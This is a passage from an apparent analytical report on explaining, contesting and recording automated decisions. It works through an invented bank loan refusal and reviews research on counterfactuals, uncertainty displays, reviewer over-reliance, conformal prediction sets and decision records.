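A counterfactual can also point someone towards evidence for overruling a prediction. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can lead to fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The link between vegan diets and fatigue is therefore probably unreliable in his case, but he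 needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to see why.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own counterfactuals and test several of them, with help from a caseworker who knows the model and earlier disputes. This is close to what-if access, but the two papers differ on how far to trust the organisation. Freiesleben and colleagues mainly consider cases where both sides want an accurate decision. Huang and Grote assume the two sides' interests conflict, so they don't want the organisation to pick the explanation. That assumption fits Robodebt much better, since the department went on averaging incomes after losing in a tribunal.

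### Reasons for the rule

Some people want to challenge the rule itself. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explanations should also cover the goals and values behind a system. Their example sheets cover software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone, and another lists the agency's ethical principles.

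Kolářová and Schmude expect justifications to help people decide whether to accept a result or contest it, and which channel to use if they contest it. They cite an earlier project in which local people helped choose the priorities of a system for distributing donated food. Their involvement made people more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else.

In the loan example, the bank could explain that staff must check incomplete files because a filled-in value may be badly wrong. This would give the applicant a standard to hold the bank to. But if staff had skipped the check and the bank stated only the rule, the applicant would be more misled than before. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency keeps to its principles in practice, which may help someone contesting a decision more than a statement of the principles would.

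### What people ask for

Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. They showed each person an invented letter from their city accusing them of renting illegally and mentioning a penalty of up to €21,750. They then gave them information about the software behind the accusation, which was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not used.

Everyone most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The information included a list of factors with SHAP values, headed by the street (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5), but the list didn't answer their question. One person asked whether the city was saying that he had rented illegally or only that he probably had, and added, "Don't give me these numbers." His question was reasonable, because the letter presented the violation as a fact, whereas the software calculated only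 a probability.

The other information people wanted depended on their situation. Someone with a permit could simply produce it. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined never having rented out their home, because that would be hard to prove. People who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the model worked, because they didn't know how they would use the information. People with experience in AI fairness wanted to question the weights and the development process.

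Almost everyone wanted information that was short, clear and relevant to their case, with details available later for those who wanted them. They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party to help. Some thought a group of people who had received the same letter could challenge the system more effectively than one person.

The case was hypothetical, and 9 of the 21 had a background in computer science or engineering, so these preferences may not be typical. But people with less technical knowledge would probably find a list of SHAP values even less useful.

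### Do fewer appeals mean better understanding?

Interviews can establish what people want, but not how an explanation affects what they do. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale:

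| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

With an explanation, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute this largely to people feeling treated with respect.

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) used three scenarios with 4,250 participants and found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer. Pfeuffer and co-authors varied both the outcome and the amount of information in an experiment with 929 people, and found that the strongest predictor of perceived fairness and trust was whether people got the outcome they wanted. A survey of how fair people find a system may therefore reflect their outcomes more than how well the organisation explained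 its decisions.

The researchers in Dublin present lower intention to appeal as a sign of trust and legitimacy. But a fall in appeals could have two very different causes. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, of which 20 are wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds:

| | Appeals against the 80 right rulings | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Total appeals | Share that succeed | Wrong rulings left standing |
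|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 16 | 56 | 29% | 4 |
| Explanation improves understanding | 24 | 18 | 42 | 43% | 2 |
| Explanation reassures everyone equally | 30 | 12 | 42 | 29% | 8 |

Appeals fall by a quarter in both cases, but the number of uncorrected wrong rulings halves in one and doubles in the other. To tell the two cases apart, a court would need to track how many appeals succeed as well as how many are filed.

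The Dublin experiment measured what people said they would do about an imagined ruling, so it can't settle which of these happens in practice. A description of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point drop from an account of how it reached its recommendation. This suggests that reassurance plays a large part, because a general description can't help people tell whether their own ruling was wrong. It might still be reasonable for people to appeal less after being told that a process is generally sound, if that is true.

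Organisations have little incentive to investigate why appeals fall. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that a review found the performance of AI in the justice system is measured only by operational efficiency. By that measure, fewer appeals look like an improvement whatever the cause.

An explanation that mentions the three gaps might instead make people more likely to appeal. This would be an improvement if the extra appeals came mostly from people with good grounds. The Dublin researchers tested explanations of how the AI worked, which are different from a statement that its output was uncertain.

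### How to word the doubt

The studies above don't establish how an organisation should express doubt to ordinary readers, but the loan example shows what each option leaves unclear. Suppose the scores from the 20 retrained models ranged from 51 to 64.

| Form | Wording | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "This was a close decision." | How close it was, and whether this refers to the score or to disagreement among models |
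| Percentage | "There was at least a 45% chance of error." | What the 45% measures |
| Frequency | "9 of 20 equally accurate versions of our model would have approved your loan." | How far apart the scores were |
| Range | "Equally accurate versions of our model gave you scores from 51 to 64." | How many versions passed you |

The words are the easiest to read, but the bank could use the same words for a split of 11 to 9 or 19 to 1. The percentage is precise, but an applicant could easily mistake it for their own chance of repaying. The range can also mislead, because it would be the same if nineteen scores were 51 and one was 64.

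A frequency seems best for explaining that models disagree, since the applicant can see exactly what the bank counted. If the applicant's job history is missing, the bank can state the number of years at which the decision would change, because applicants know their own history. Before adopting any of these explanations, a bank should ask some applicants what they think the sentence means.

### A more useful refusal letter

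Using the same facts as before, the bank could write:

> We have refused your loan. You scored 55, and the pass mark is 60. Your card use (60% of your limit) and your income ($3,000 a month) lowered your score the most. This decision may be wrong, for three reasons. First, we did not know how long you have been in your current job, so we used 4 years, the average for our applicants. If you have been there for at least six and a half years, you would have passed. Please send us a payslip or a letter from your employer showing when you started. Second, our rules say that a member of staff must check an incomplete file before we refuse a loan, and nobody checked yours. A member of staff will now do so, whether or not you reply. Third, the decision was close. We tried 20 equally accurate versions of our scoring model, and 9 would have approved your loan. All 20 used our estimate of 4 years. You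 can also send us anything else that shows you are likely to repay, such as a record of rent payments. Call us if you would like help, a copy of the details we hold about you, or a new result based on corrected details.

The bank mentions the missing job history first because the applicant can act on it immediately. It asks for a particular document and states the figure that would change the result. It also explains that the 20 models used the same estimate, because otherwise the applicant might think that eleven models had produced a refusal from the correct facts.

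The staff check goes ahead whether or not the applicant replies, because the bank's rules already required it and some applicants will never answer. If the bank offered a check only on request, applicants would have to ask for something the bank was already obliged to do.

A bank that knew enough to write this letter could instead have asked for the missing figure and had someone check the file before refusing. The letter is therefore most useful as a correction, when the bank discovers the problems after a refusal. Staff could also draft the letter before refusing, as a test. If they would have to write "Nobody checked yours", they can check the file first.

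### Too much information

This letter is several times as long as the original, and people may stop reading before the part that would help them. The interviews by Yurrita and colleagues support keeping it short and giving the rest to applicants who ask. The applicant doesn't need all 20 scores or a SHAP value for every input. Each of the three problems can be explained in a few sentences, and a bank would include only those that applied. If the file was complete, the check was done properly and the 20 models agreed, the letter would be about as short as the original.

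A more serious problem is that informing people can shift work onto them. Kolářová and Schmude compare this to cookie banners, which make people responsible for protecting their own privacy and lead many to give up. They argue that institutions should remain responsible for checking whether their decisions are correct. Many of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed also resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

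### Gaming

Applicants might also use the information to cheat. Someone who learns that six and a half years in their job is enough could claim seven, so the bank asks for a payslip.

The letter also reveals part of the formula. Going from 4 years to 6.5 raises the score from 55 to 60, so each year must be worth 2 points. If the bank wanted to keep this secret, it could leave out the score or write only that a longer job history would help. But then an applicant with five years in the job might go to the trouble of finding a payslip and still reach only 57.

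Huang and Grote are also concerned that explanations could increase inequality, because people who are already well off find it easier to adjust their behaviour to suit a model. This concern applies mainly to advice about what to change. It is a weak objection to telling someone that a field was blank or that nobody checked the file, because neither fact helps them look like a better borrower than they are.

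The replies will also be biased, because refused applicants will correct the record when the truth would help them, but approved applicants receive no letter. If the bank approved someone because it assumed they had been in their job for four years, when they had been there for only one, that person has no reason to complain. Letters to refused applicants can therefore correct only the errors that hurt applicants, and the bank will keep making errors that help them. It can avoid both by asking every applicant for the missing figure before it decides.

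## Do reviewers decide better when uncertainty is shown to them?

When the bank learns that nobody checked the refused applicant's file, it passes the file to a loan officer. The officer sees the score of 55, the pass mark of 60 and the two reasons from the letter. Both reasons are true, so an officer who compares them with the file will probably confirm the refusal.

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting output that is right. An uncertainty display that only makes reviewers more suspicious will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a useful display has to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

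### Why a plausible explanation can increase over-reliance

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if wrong outputs come with noticeably worse explanations. Otherwise, it mainly makes the reviewer more confident. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, observed this in 27 people who solved visual puzzles. Before seeing the AI's answer, they chose the right missing panel 37.0% of the time. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after they also saw the AI's explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without making them more accurate.

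AI advice can have a similar effect even when it comes with no explanation. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to the advice suspended judgement about 16 percentage points less often. They were also more confident, but about 18 points less accurate. Paying people for accuracy didn't remove the effect on their willingness to suspend judgement.

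Cohen and colleagues then gave new groups ten problems each, chosen so that the AI was right about six of them. A person's accuracy therefore depends on two habits:

accuracy = 0.6 × (share of right answers followed) + 0.4 × (share of wrong answers corrected)

Someone who always copied the AI would score 60%. The groups, each of 20 people, did as follows:

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
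|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law-school logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

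On the puzzles, people who saw an explanation corrected less than half as many errors as those who saw probabilities, though with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations clearly helped most, and probabilities helped no more than the answer alone. The results probably differed because readers can check an argument about a passage against the passage, but find it hard to compare a paragraph about a visual pattern with the pattern. Even so, people who saw the AI's explanations left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

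The loan officer can also check the bank's list of reasons, but this won't expose the error because it is in an input that the list doesn't mention.

### What the officer could see instead

Suppose the bank has calibrated its scores, so that a score of 55 means a 55% chance of repayment. It could give the officer any of these displays:

| Display | What the officer sees | What it leaves unclear |
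|---|---|---|
| Probability | "55% chance of repayment" | Whether equally good models agree |
| Range | "Equally accurate models give 51% to 64%" | How many models are above the pass mark |
| Set of possible answers | "Repay or default" | Which answer is more likely |
| Warning | "Low confidence: check carefully" | What to check |
| Missing inputs | "Years in job not recorded; we used 4" | Whether the recorded inputs are correct |
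| No recommendation | The application without a score | Anything the model got right |

A probability is the most flexible of these if it is well calibrated, because reviewers can weigh it against how bad each mistake would be. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. If missing a melanoma were 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A list containing melanoma and psoriasis doesn't show whether the chance of melanoma is 3% or 60%.

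A single probability can look more reliable than it is. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, gives the example of a medical tool that reports a 31% risk of sleep apnoea. A range of 29% to 33% would suggest a stable result, while one of 5% to 95% would suggest that the doctor should ignore the result. Readers may also be unsure whether the 31% means the share of similar patients who have the condition or the share of nights on which this patient has it.

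### Recent experiments with confidence displays

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

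None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without one was right 65.7% of the time and the others between 61.7% and 64.8%, which is not a significant difference. But the displays changed behaviour. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without a display, although people who judged every answer correctly would have agreed only 50% of the time. The step-by-step diagram reduced the share of questions on which people opened a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%.

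Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer for themselves, so they felt less need to look elsewhere. That would be a sensible way to save time if the scores were reliable, but the researchers deliberately didn't select for reliability. They wanted to reflect current language models, which are often confident about wrong answers.

Two other recent studies found weak effects. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and the three groups reported relying on the system about equally. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched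 answers, though its effect varied considerably with the quality of the AI's explanation.

An older result may explain why even accurate confidence figures can fail to help. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people accepted recommendations more often when the AI's confidence was high, as they should, but made no better decisions overall. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, say this was because people also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. A low confidence figure is useful to the loan officer only if the officer can do something the model can't, such as phone the applicant.

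### Hedges work when they are in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues also tested verbal hedges. In their task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI, which picks them out and places them on a board the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece.

With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of each chosen piece to the messages, and an expression of doubt when the move was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

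This is a large improvement, but the researchers placed the hedges using knowledge of which moves were wrong, which a real system doesn't have. They therefore tried placing hedges where the model's confidence was low. But its confidence was lower for a random wrong move than for a random right one only about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. People still followed these hedges but didn't make better decisions, and the researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

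Flagging missing inputs avoids this problem. The bank has to estimate how likely its model is to be wrong, but its software can record exactly which fields were blank. A flag on the job history would always mark a field that was actually blank, even if some blanks turned out not to matter.

### How a prediction set works

A prediction set lists every answer that the system can't rule out at a chosen level of reliability. The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with almost any model. To build sets that contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, the bank would take these steps:

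1. Select 99 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and whose records it did not use to train the model.
2. For each borrower, calculate how badly the true outcome fitted the model, as 1 minus the probability the model gave to that outcome. If the model gave someone an 80% chance of repaying, the misfit is 0.2 if they repaid and 0.8 if they defaulted.
3. Sort the 99 misfits and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose this is 0.70.
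4. For a new applicant, calculate the misfit of each possible outcome and keep every outcome within the limit.

An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets the set "repay", because the misfit for repayment, 0.15, is within the limit and the misfit for default, 0.85, is not. The refused applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, so the misfits are 0.45 for repayment and 0.55 for default. Both are within the limit, so the set is "repay or default".

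If the new applicant is just like the 99 past borrowers, the misfit of the applicant's true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the misfits are ranked. It falls within the limit in 90 of those places, which gives the 90%. For n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the bank sets the limit at the misfit ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

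The argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model produces larger sets, and one that can't tell borrowers apart at all might give almost everyone the set "repay or default".

### When the 90% doesn't hold

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble past ones, and in lending they may not. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its 99 past borrowers all passed an earlier check. The refused applicant did not, so the guarantee may not hold for people like them. An economic downturn could make the guarantee unreliable for all applicants.

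The 90% is also an average over many applicants, as Hullman and colleagues stress, though some researchers have wrongly described prediction sets as "personalised". Suppose the sets are right for 95% of applicants with complete files and for 70% of those with a blank field. If a fifth of files have a blank, the average is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The bank could truthfully advertise 90% while its sets failed nearly a third of the people with incomplete files.

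Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that the average guarantee still holds when software fills in blanks by any of the usual methods. But in their simulations with three inputs, the sets contained the truth far less often than guaranteed when the most informative input was missing, and even less often when a second was also missing. They argue that this is unfair, because a patient whose record is incomplete through bad luck shouldn't get a less reliable prediction.

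Their remedy is to hide the same input in the past cases. The bank would replace the job histories of its 99 borrowers with the average and recalculate the misfits. The model would usually fit worse without this information, so the limit might rise from 0.70 to 0.80. More applicants would then get "repay or default", which fairly describes what the bank knows about them.

This remedy assumes that fields are blank at random. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, removed that assumption by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, although in practice the bank would have to estimate the weights. Another obstacle is the number of possible patterns, since 20 inputs that can each be present or missing produce 2²⁰, or more than a million. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) therefore aims for an exact guarantee only for patterns that occur in the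 available data, and an approximate one for the rest.

### Trials of prediction sets

The main trials date from 2024. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some people got no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers whose length varied with the model's uncertainty.

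People with prediction sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three. Their advantage over the other groups was greatest when the set contained a single answer. They were not consistently faster.

The model alone would have scored 67.2% on the comments, and it also beat the assisted people on the names. Prediction sets helped people improve on their own judgement, but an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better using the model alone on two of the three tasks.

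*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, which tested whether the sets helped equally with cases from different groups. In one task, 200 people guessed occupations from photographs. Prediction sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% when the person pictured was younger, but by only 8% when older.

Making the sets contain the truth equally often for every age group widened the gap between the groups. The odds then rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The figures for older people were too uncertain to rely on individually, but the gap between groups also widened in the two other tasks, which used written biographies and voice recordings. To include the truth more often for a group on which the model is less accurate, the software has to add more answers to that group's sets, and longer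 sets are less helpful. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long on average instead.

These tasks had between 8 and 20 possible answers, so a short set ruled out many of them. A loan has only two outcomes, so any non-empty set that expresses uncertainty must be "repay or default", which only warns the loan officer that the prediction is uncertain. The method would suit a doctor choosing among diagnoses, or an official deciding which of a dozen benefits someone can claim, much better than it suits the loan officer.

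### Should the bank hide an uncertain prediction?

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to handle predictions whose confidence falls below a set limit. In "selective abstention", the software withholds the prediction and the reviewer decides alone. In "selective friction", the reviewer sees the prediction with its confidence, as a warning meant to slow them down. The paper is a legal analysis and includes no experiment.

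Both policies can disadvantage groups about whom the bank has less data. Suppose the bank has 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, and confidence is too low for 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority. The bank then flags 80 majority and 60 minority files. Minority applicants are 20% of all applicants but 43% of those who must wait for a manual decision, which depends more on which officer handles the file.

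Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful indirect discrimination, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues accept that more accurate lending is a legitimate aim, but argue that withholding predictions would probably not be proportionate, because showing them with a warning could achieve the same aim with less harm. They therefore prefer warnings, though they accept that warnings might be discriminatory too.

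This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to delay. With the same limit, both policies flag the same 140 files, and a warning is supposed to slow the officer down. The case for warnings therefore depends on whether officers decide better or more fairly when they see an uncertain prediction than when they see none, which is an empirical question. Sargeant and colleagues cite one discouraging study of human overrides, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). In that study, a small group of decision-makers outperformed the algorithm, but most overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. Officers with no prediction would have even more room for such errors.

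An officer might also hold the warning against the applicant. Gray describes "uncertainty bias", in which a cautious algorithm refuses people from minorities because it has little data about them. For example, a lender might estimate a 70% chance of repayment for each of two applicants, with a range of 65% to 75% for one and 50% to 90% for the other. If it lends only when the bottom of the range is above 60%, it refuses the second applicant. Gray blames algorithms that can't output "I don't know", but a nervous officer who sees both ranges could easily make the same choice.

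The bank also has to decide what triggers the warning. Sargeant and colleagues measure confidence as

½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives to its own prediction. At 80% this is 0.69, whether or not equally good models agree, so the bank would also need a limit on how many of them may disagree.

Finally, people stop heeding warnings if most of them are false alarms. Gray recalls a 2015 accident on a British rollercoaster in which two people lost legs. The operators had seen so many false alarms that they bypassed the safety system when its warning was correct. Flagging only some files can also encourage reviewers to rely too much on the system for the rest, and Sargeant and colleagues worry that reviewers will simply approve any decision that appears certain.

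### Would a busy caseworker respond the same way?

The displays probably look better in laboratory studies than they would in casework. In both trials of prediction sets, people practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after each later example, so they could quickly learn how far to trust the sets. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

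The AI in the experiments was also often wrong, with an error rate of 40% to 50% in the main experiments by Cohen and colleagues and in the one by Villavicencio and colleagues. If a bank's system is wrong about one file in 20, an officer may confirm a long run of sound decisions before reaching a wrong one, and will probably be less alert by then. The time available for review also matters. People in the medical experiment spent an average of 24 minutes on eight questions and two questionnaires, while some staff at Veterans Affairs had only hours to defend whole contracts.

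But caseworkers know their field and can request documents, which most participants couldn't do, so a low confidence figure might be more useful to them than it was to people recruited online.

Prediction sets have the best support of the displays in these experiments, but only for tasks where there are many possible answers and the model can usually narrow them down. Probabilities and ranges are worth showing if the organisation has tested their calibration and the reviewer has some way to resolve the doubt. General warnings need to be accurate and rare. Explanations help when the reviewer can check them against the evidence and the error is somewhere the reviewer would look.

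None of these experiments tested a list of missing inputs, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Such a list requires no understanding of probability, the software can produce it without error, and it gives the reviewer a specific task. An organisation can also use uncertainty without showing it to reviewers, by using it to decide which files they spend time on. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that accepts the AI's answer whenever its top probability is well ahead of the second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, against 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so it may not hold for new ones.

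The officer should first see that the refused applicant's job history is blank and that the decision would change at 6.5 years. The score and the split among the models can come later, because a phone call to the applicant could change both.

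## What records keep the gaps visible after the decision?

The loan officer can see that the job history was blank only if the software noted the blank before filling in the average. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system, such as specifications, test results and staff manuals, from records that the system produces as it runs. Documents about the bank's system describe how it should treat every file, so finding out what happened to a particular file requires a record of that decision.

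### Why documents about the system can't show a gap

Suppose the bank has thoroughly documented its scoring system: its purpose (small personal loans), its accuracy on past borrowers, a known weakness (incomplete files) and its approved limits, including the rule that staff must check an incomplete file before a refusal. These documents are the same for the refused applicant, whose incomplete file staff didn't check, and for someone whose incomplete file they did check. The documents therefore can't show which file the bank mishandled, however detailed they are. A warning that scores are unreliable without a job history also doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know that theirs was missing.

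The bank still needs these documents, because "no staff action" in a decision record indicates a breach only if a rule required staff to act. The decision record should therefore identify the version of the rules that applied that day.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly distinguishes between explaining how an organisation governs its system and explaining a particular outcome. To explain an outcome, the organisation should make clear which input data it used and where the data came from. In the loan example, naming the source of the "4 years" would reveal the blank.

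### A decision record for the loan

With some invented dates and version numbers, the record of the refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the loan | Can the bank reconstruct it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and date | Income $3,000 a month (application form, 3 March); card use 60% (credit bureau, 2 March) | Only if it keeps the form and the bureau's report |
| Filled-in values, with method | Years in job: blank on the form; software used 4, the average for all applicants | Not from the number 4 alone |
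| Score and uncertainty | 55; of 20 equally accurate models, 9 would approve, with scores from 51 to 64 | Yes, with the same inputs, training data and code |
| Cut-off in force | 60 | Only from a dated log of changes |
| System version | Scoring model 3.2 | Only from a dated log of changes |
| Approved limits checked | Loan type: within limits. Staff check of incomplete file before refusal: breached | Only if it keeps the old rules and a log of staff actions |
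| Human actions, with time and reason | None before the refusal | No |
| Explanation sent | Full text of the letter, sent 3 March at 10:05 | Not reliably, because staff may have changed the template |

The software has to flag a filled-in value when it creates it. Suppose the bank stores only the number 4. Among 10,000 files, 800 applicants really have been in their job for 4 years, and the software has filled in a 4 for another 500. Someone who finds a 4 in one of these files a year later knows only that there is a 500 in 1,300 chance, about 38%, that it is an estimate. (An average of 4.13 years would be easier to spot, unless somebody had rounded it.)

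The bank also can't rely on memory for human actions. An officer who checks most incomplete files might sincerely remember checking this one.

By contrast, the bank can run the 20 models months later if it has kept what it needs. If it didn't run them before refusing the loan, the original entry should be "not tested", with the later result added under its own date. Otherwise, a reviewer might think the bank knew about the 11 to 9 split when it sent the letter.

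Corrections need the same treatment. If the officer phones the applicant and learns they have been in the job for seven years, the bank should record the 7 and keep the original 4. If it replaced the 4, the file would contain inputs worth 61 points next to a score of 55, and nobody could tell whether the bank had lacked the information or miscalculated the score.

Some inputs come from other organisations. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording how data flows between systems before and after a decision, partly so that organisations can check their suppliers. In the loan example, the bank would identify the credit bureau's report, and the bureau would record which card companies supplied the balances. Cobbe and colleagues recommend that organisations arrange in advance for ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information.

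### Writing the letter from the record

A complete record won't help the applicant if the bank's letter leaves out the same facts as before. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, describe a way to generate explanations from the logged history of a decision:

1. Legal or business experts list what each explanation must contain and write an example of it.
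2. Engineers make sure that the system logs every item on the list and how it led to the decision.
3. They write a query that finds those items for any given decision.
4. They turn the example into a template, which the software completes with the results of the query.

The bank's software could add a sentence to the letter for every filled-in value in the decision record: "We did not have your [input], so we used [value], [method]." For the loan, this would disclose the missing job history. The software could also add a sentence for any breached limit, and block any letter for which a required entry was missing. Employees would no longer have to remember to mention missing information, and could omit it only by changing the record or the template.

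This works only if the experts put the gaps on their list. In a sample requirement for a credit card refusal, Huynh and colleagues ask for the main data points used in the decision. A bank could meet that requirement without mentioning a blank field.

Huynh and colleagues used fixed templates because explanations required by law must be precise, and generative AI can produce false statements. They tested the method on simulated decisions about school places and credit cards. Each of the 12 sentences about school places took about two hours to set up. Each of the 34 sentences about credit cards took about 6.5 hours, but that figure includes some of the time spent building the software.

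At two hours a sentence, the bank would need half a day to add one about filled-in values and another about skipped checks. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the engineers already knew the method well and the figure excludes legal analysis and the work of connecting the software to a real system. The 12 people who gave feedback on the explanations worked for a credit bureau or a school admissions team. Their feedback was very positive, but it doesn't show that a refused applicant would understand the letters.

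During development, the engineers sometimes found that the system had never logged the data a sentence needed, so they had to change what it logged. A bank could check for the same problem by drafting its letters before it settles the design of its decision record.

### When flags are blank or badly defined

If staff can leave a flag blank, the software can't distinguish "nothing was missing" from "nobody checked". The bank should therefore require one of three entries (yes, no or not checked) and hold back any refusal letter whose record contains a "not checked" entry.

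Defining the flags well is harder. If the software checks for missing inputs after it has filled the blanks, it will never find any. If "checked by staff" means only that an officer opened the file, a file opened for two seconds will count as checked. A test for missing income would have passed the Robodebt files because they contained annual totals, even though the decisions required fortnightly incomes.

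A letter without a flag can also look like proof that the file was complete, just as reviewers may trust unflagged files too much.

Automatic checks catch some of these failures. Brandes designed a standard format for decision records and found that a record could pass the basic format check even when all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were blank. Stricter checks rejected that record, but they all accepted one in which Brandes had changed a dissenting vote to agreement. To expose a false entry, someone has to compare the record with another that the decision-maker didn't write. The bank could compare the entry "checked by staff" with a log of who opened the file and for how long.

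Brandes also examined 25 real records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict content and submit those reasons to a public database. In 18 of the 25 entries, each from a different platform, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the database has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another disclosed that, to upload its entry, it had filled in a date it didn't know by copying one from another field. The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the coding. But it supports Brandes's warning that platforms can fill in a required field without providing the information it is meant to hold.

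### How complete is the documentation in use?

Researchers have mostly studied model cards, which are short documents about a model's purpose, performance and limitations. Many of these cards come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of them, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected cards by hand and found that about 74% gave no information about evaluation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), which also covered documents from companies and from the code-sharing site GitHub, found that only 32% described situations where people should not use the model.

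*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 model cards. The choice of cards may explain much of the difference, since *What's documented in AI?* found that the top models had more detailed cards. Even in the newer sample, developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

These cards describe models that developers share publicly, so they may be weak evidence about a bank's internal documents. However, developers seem much more willing to describe how they built a model than where it fails, and reviewers mainly need to know about the failures.

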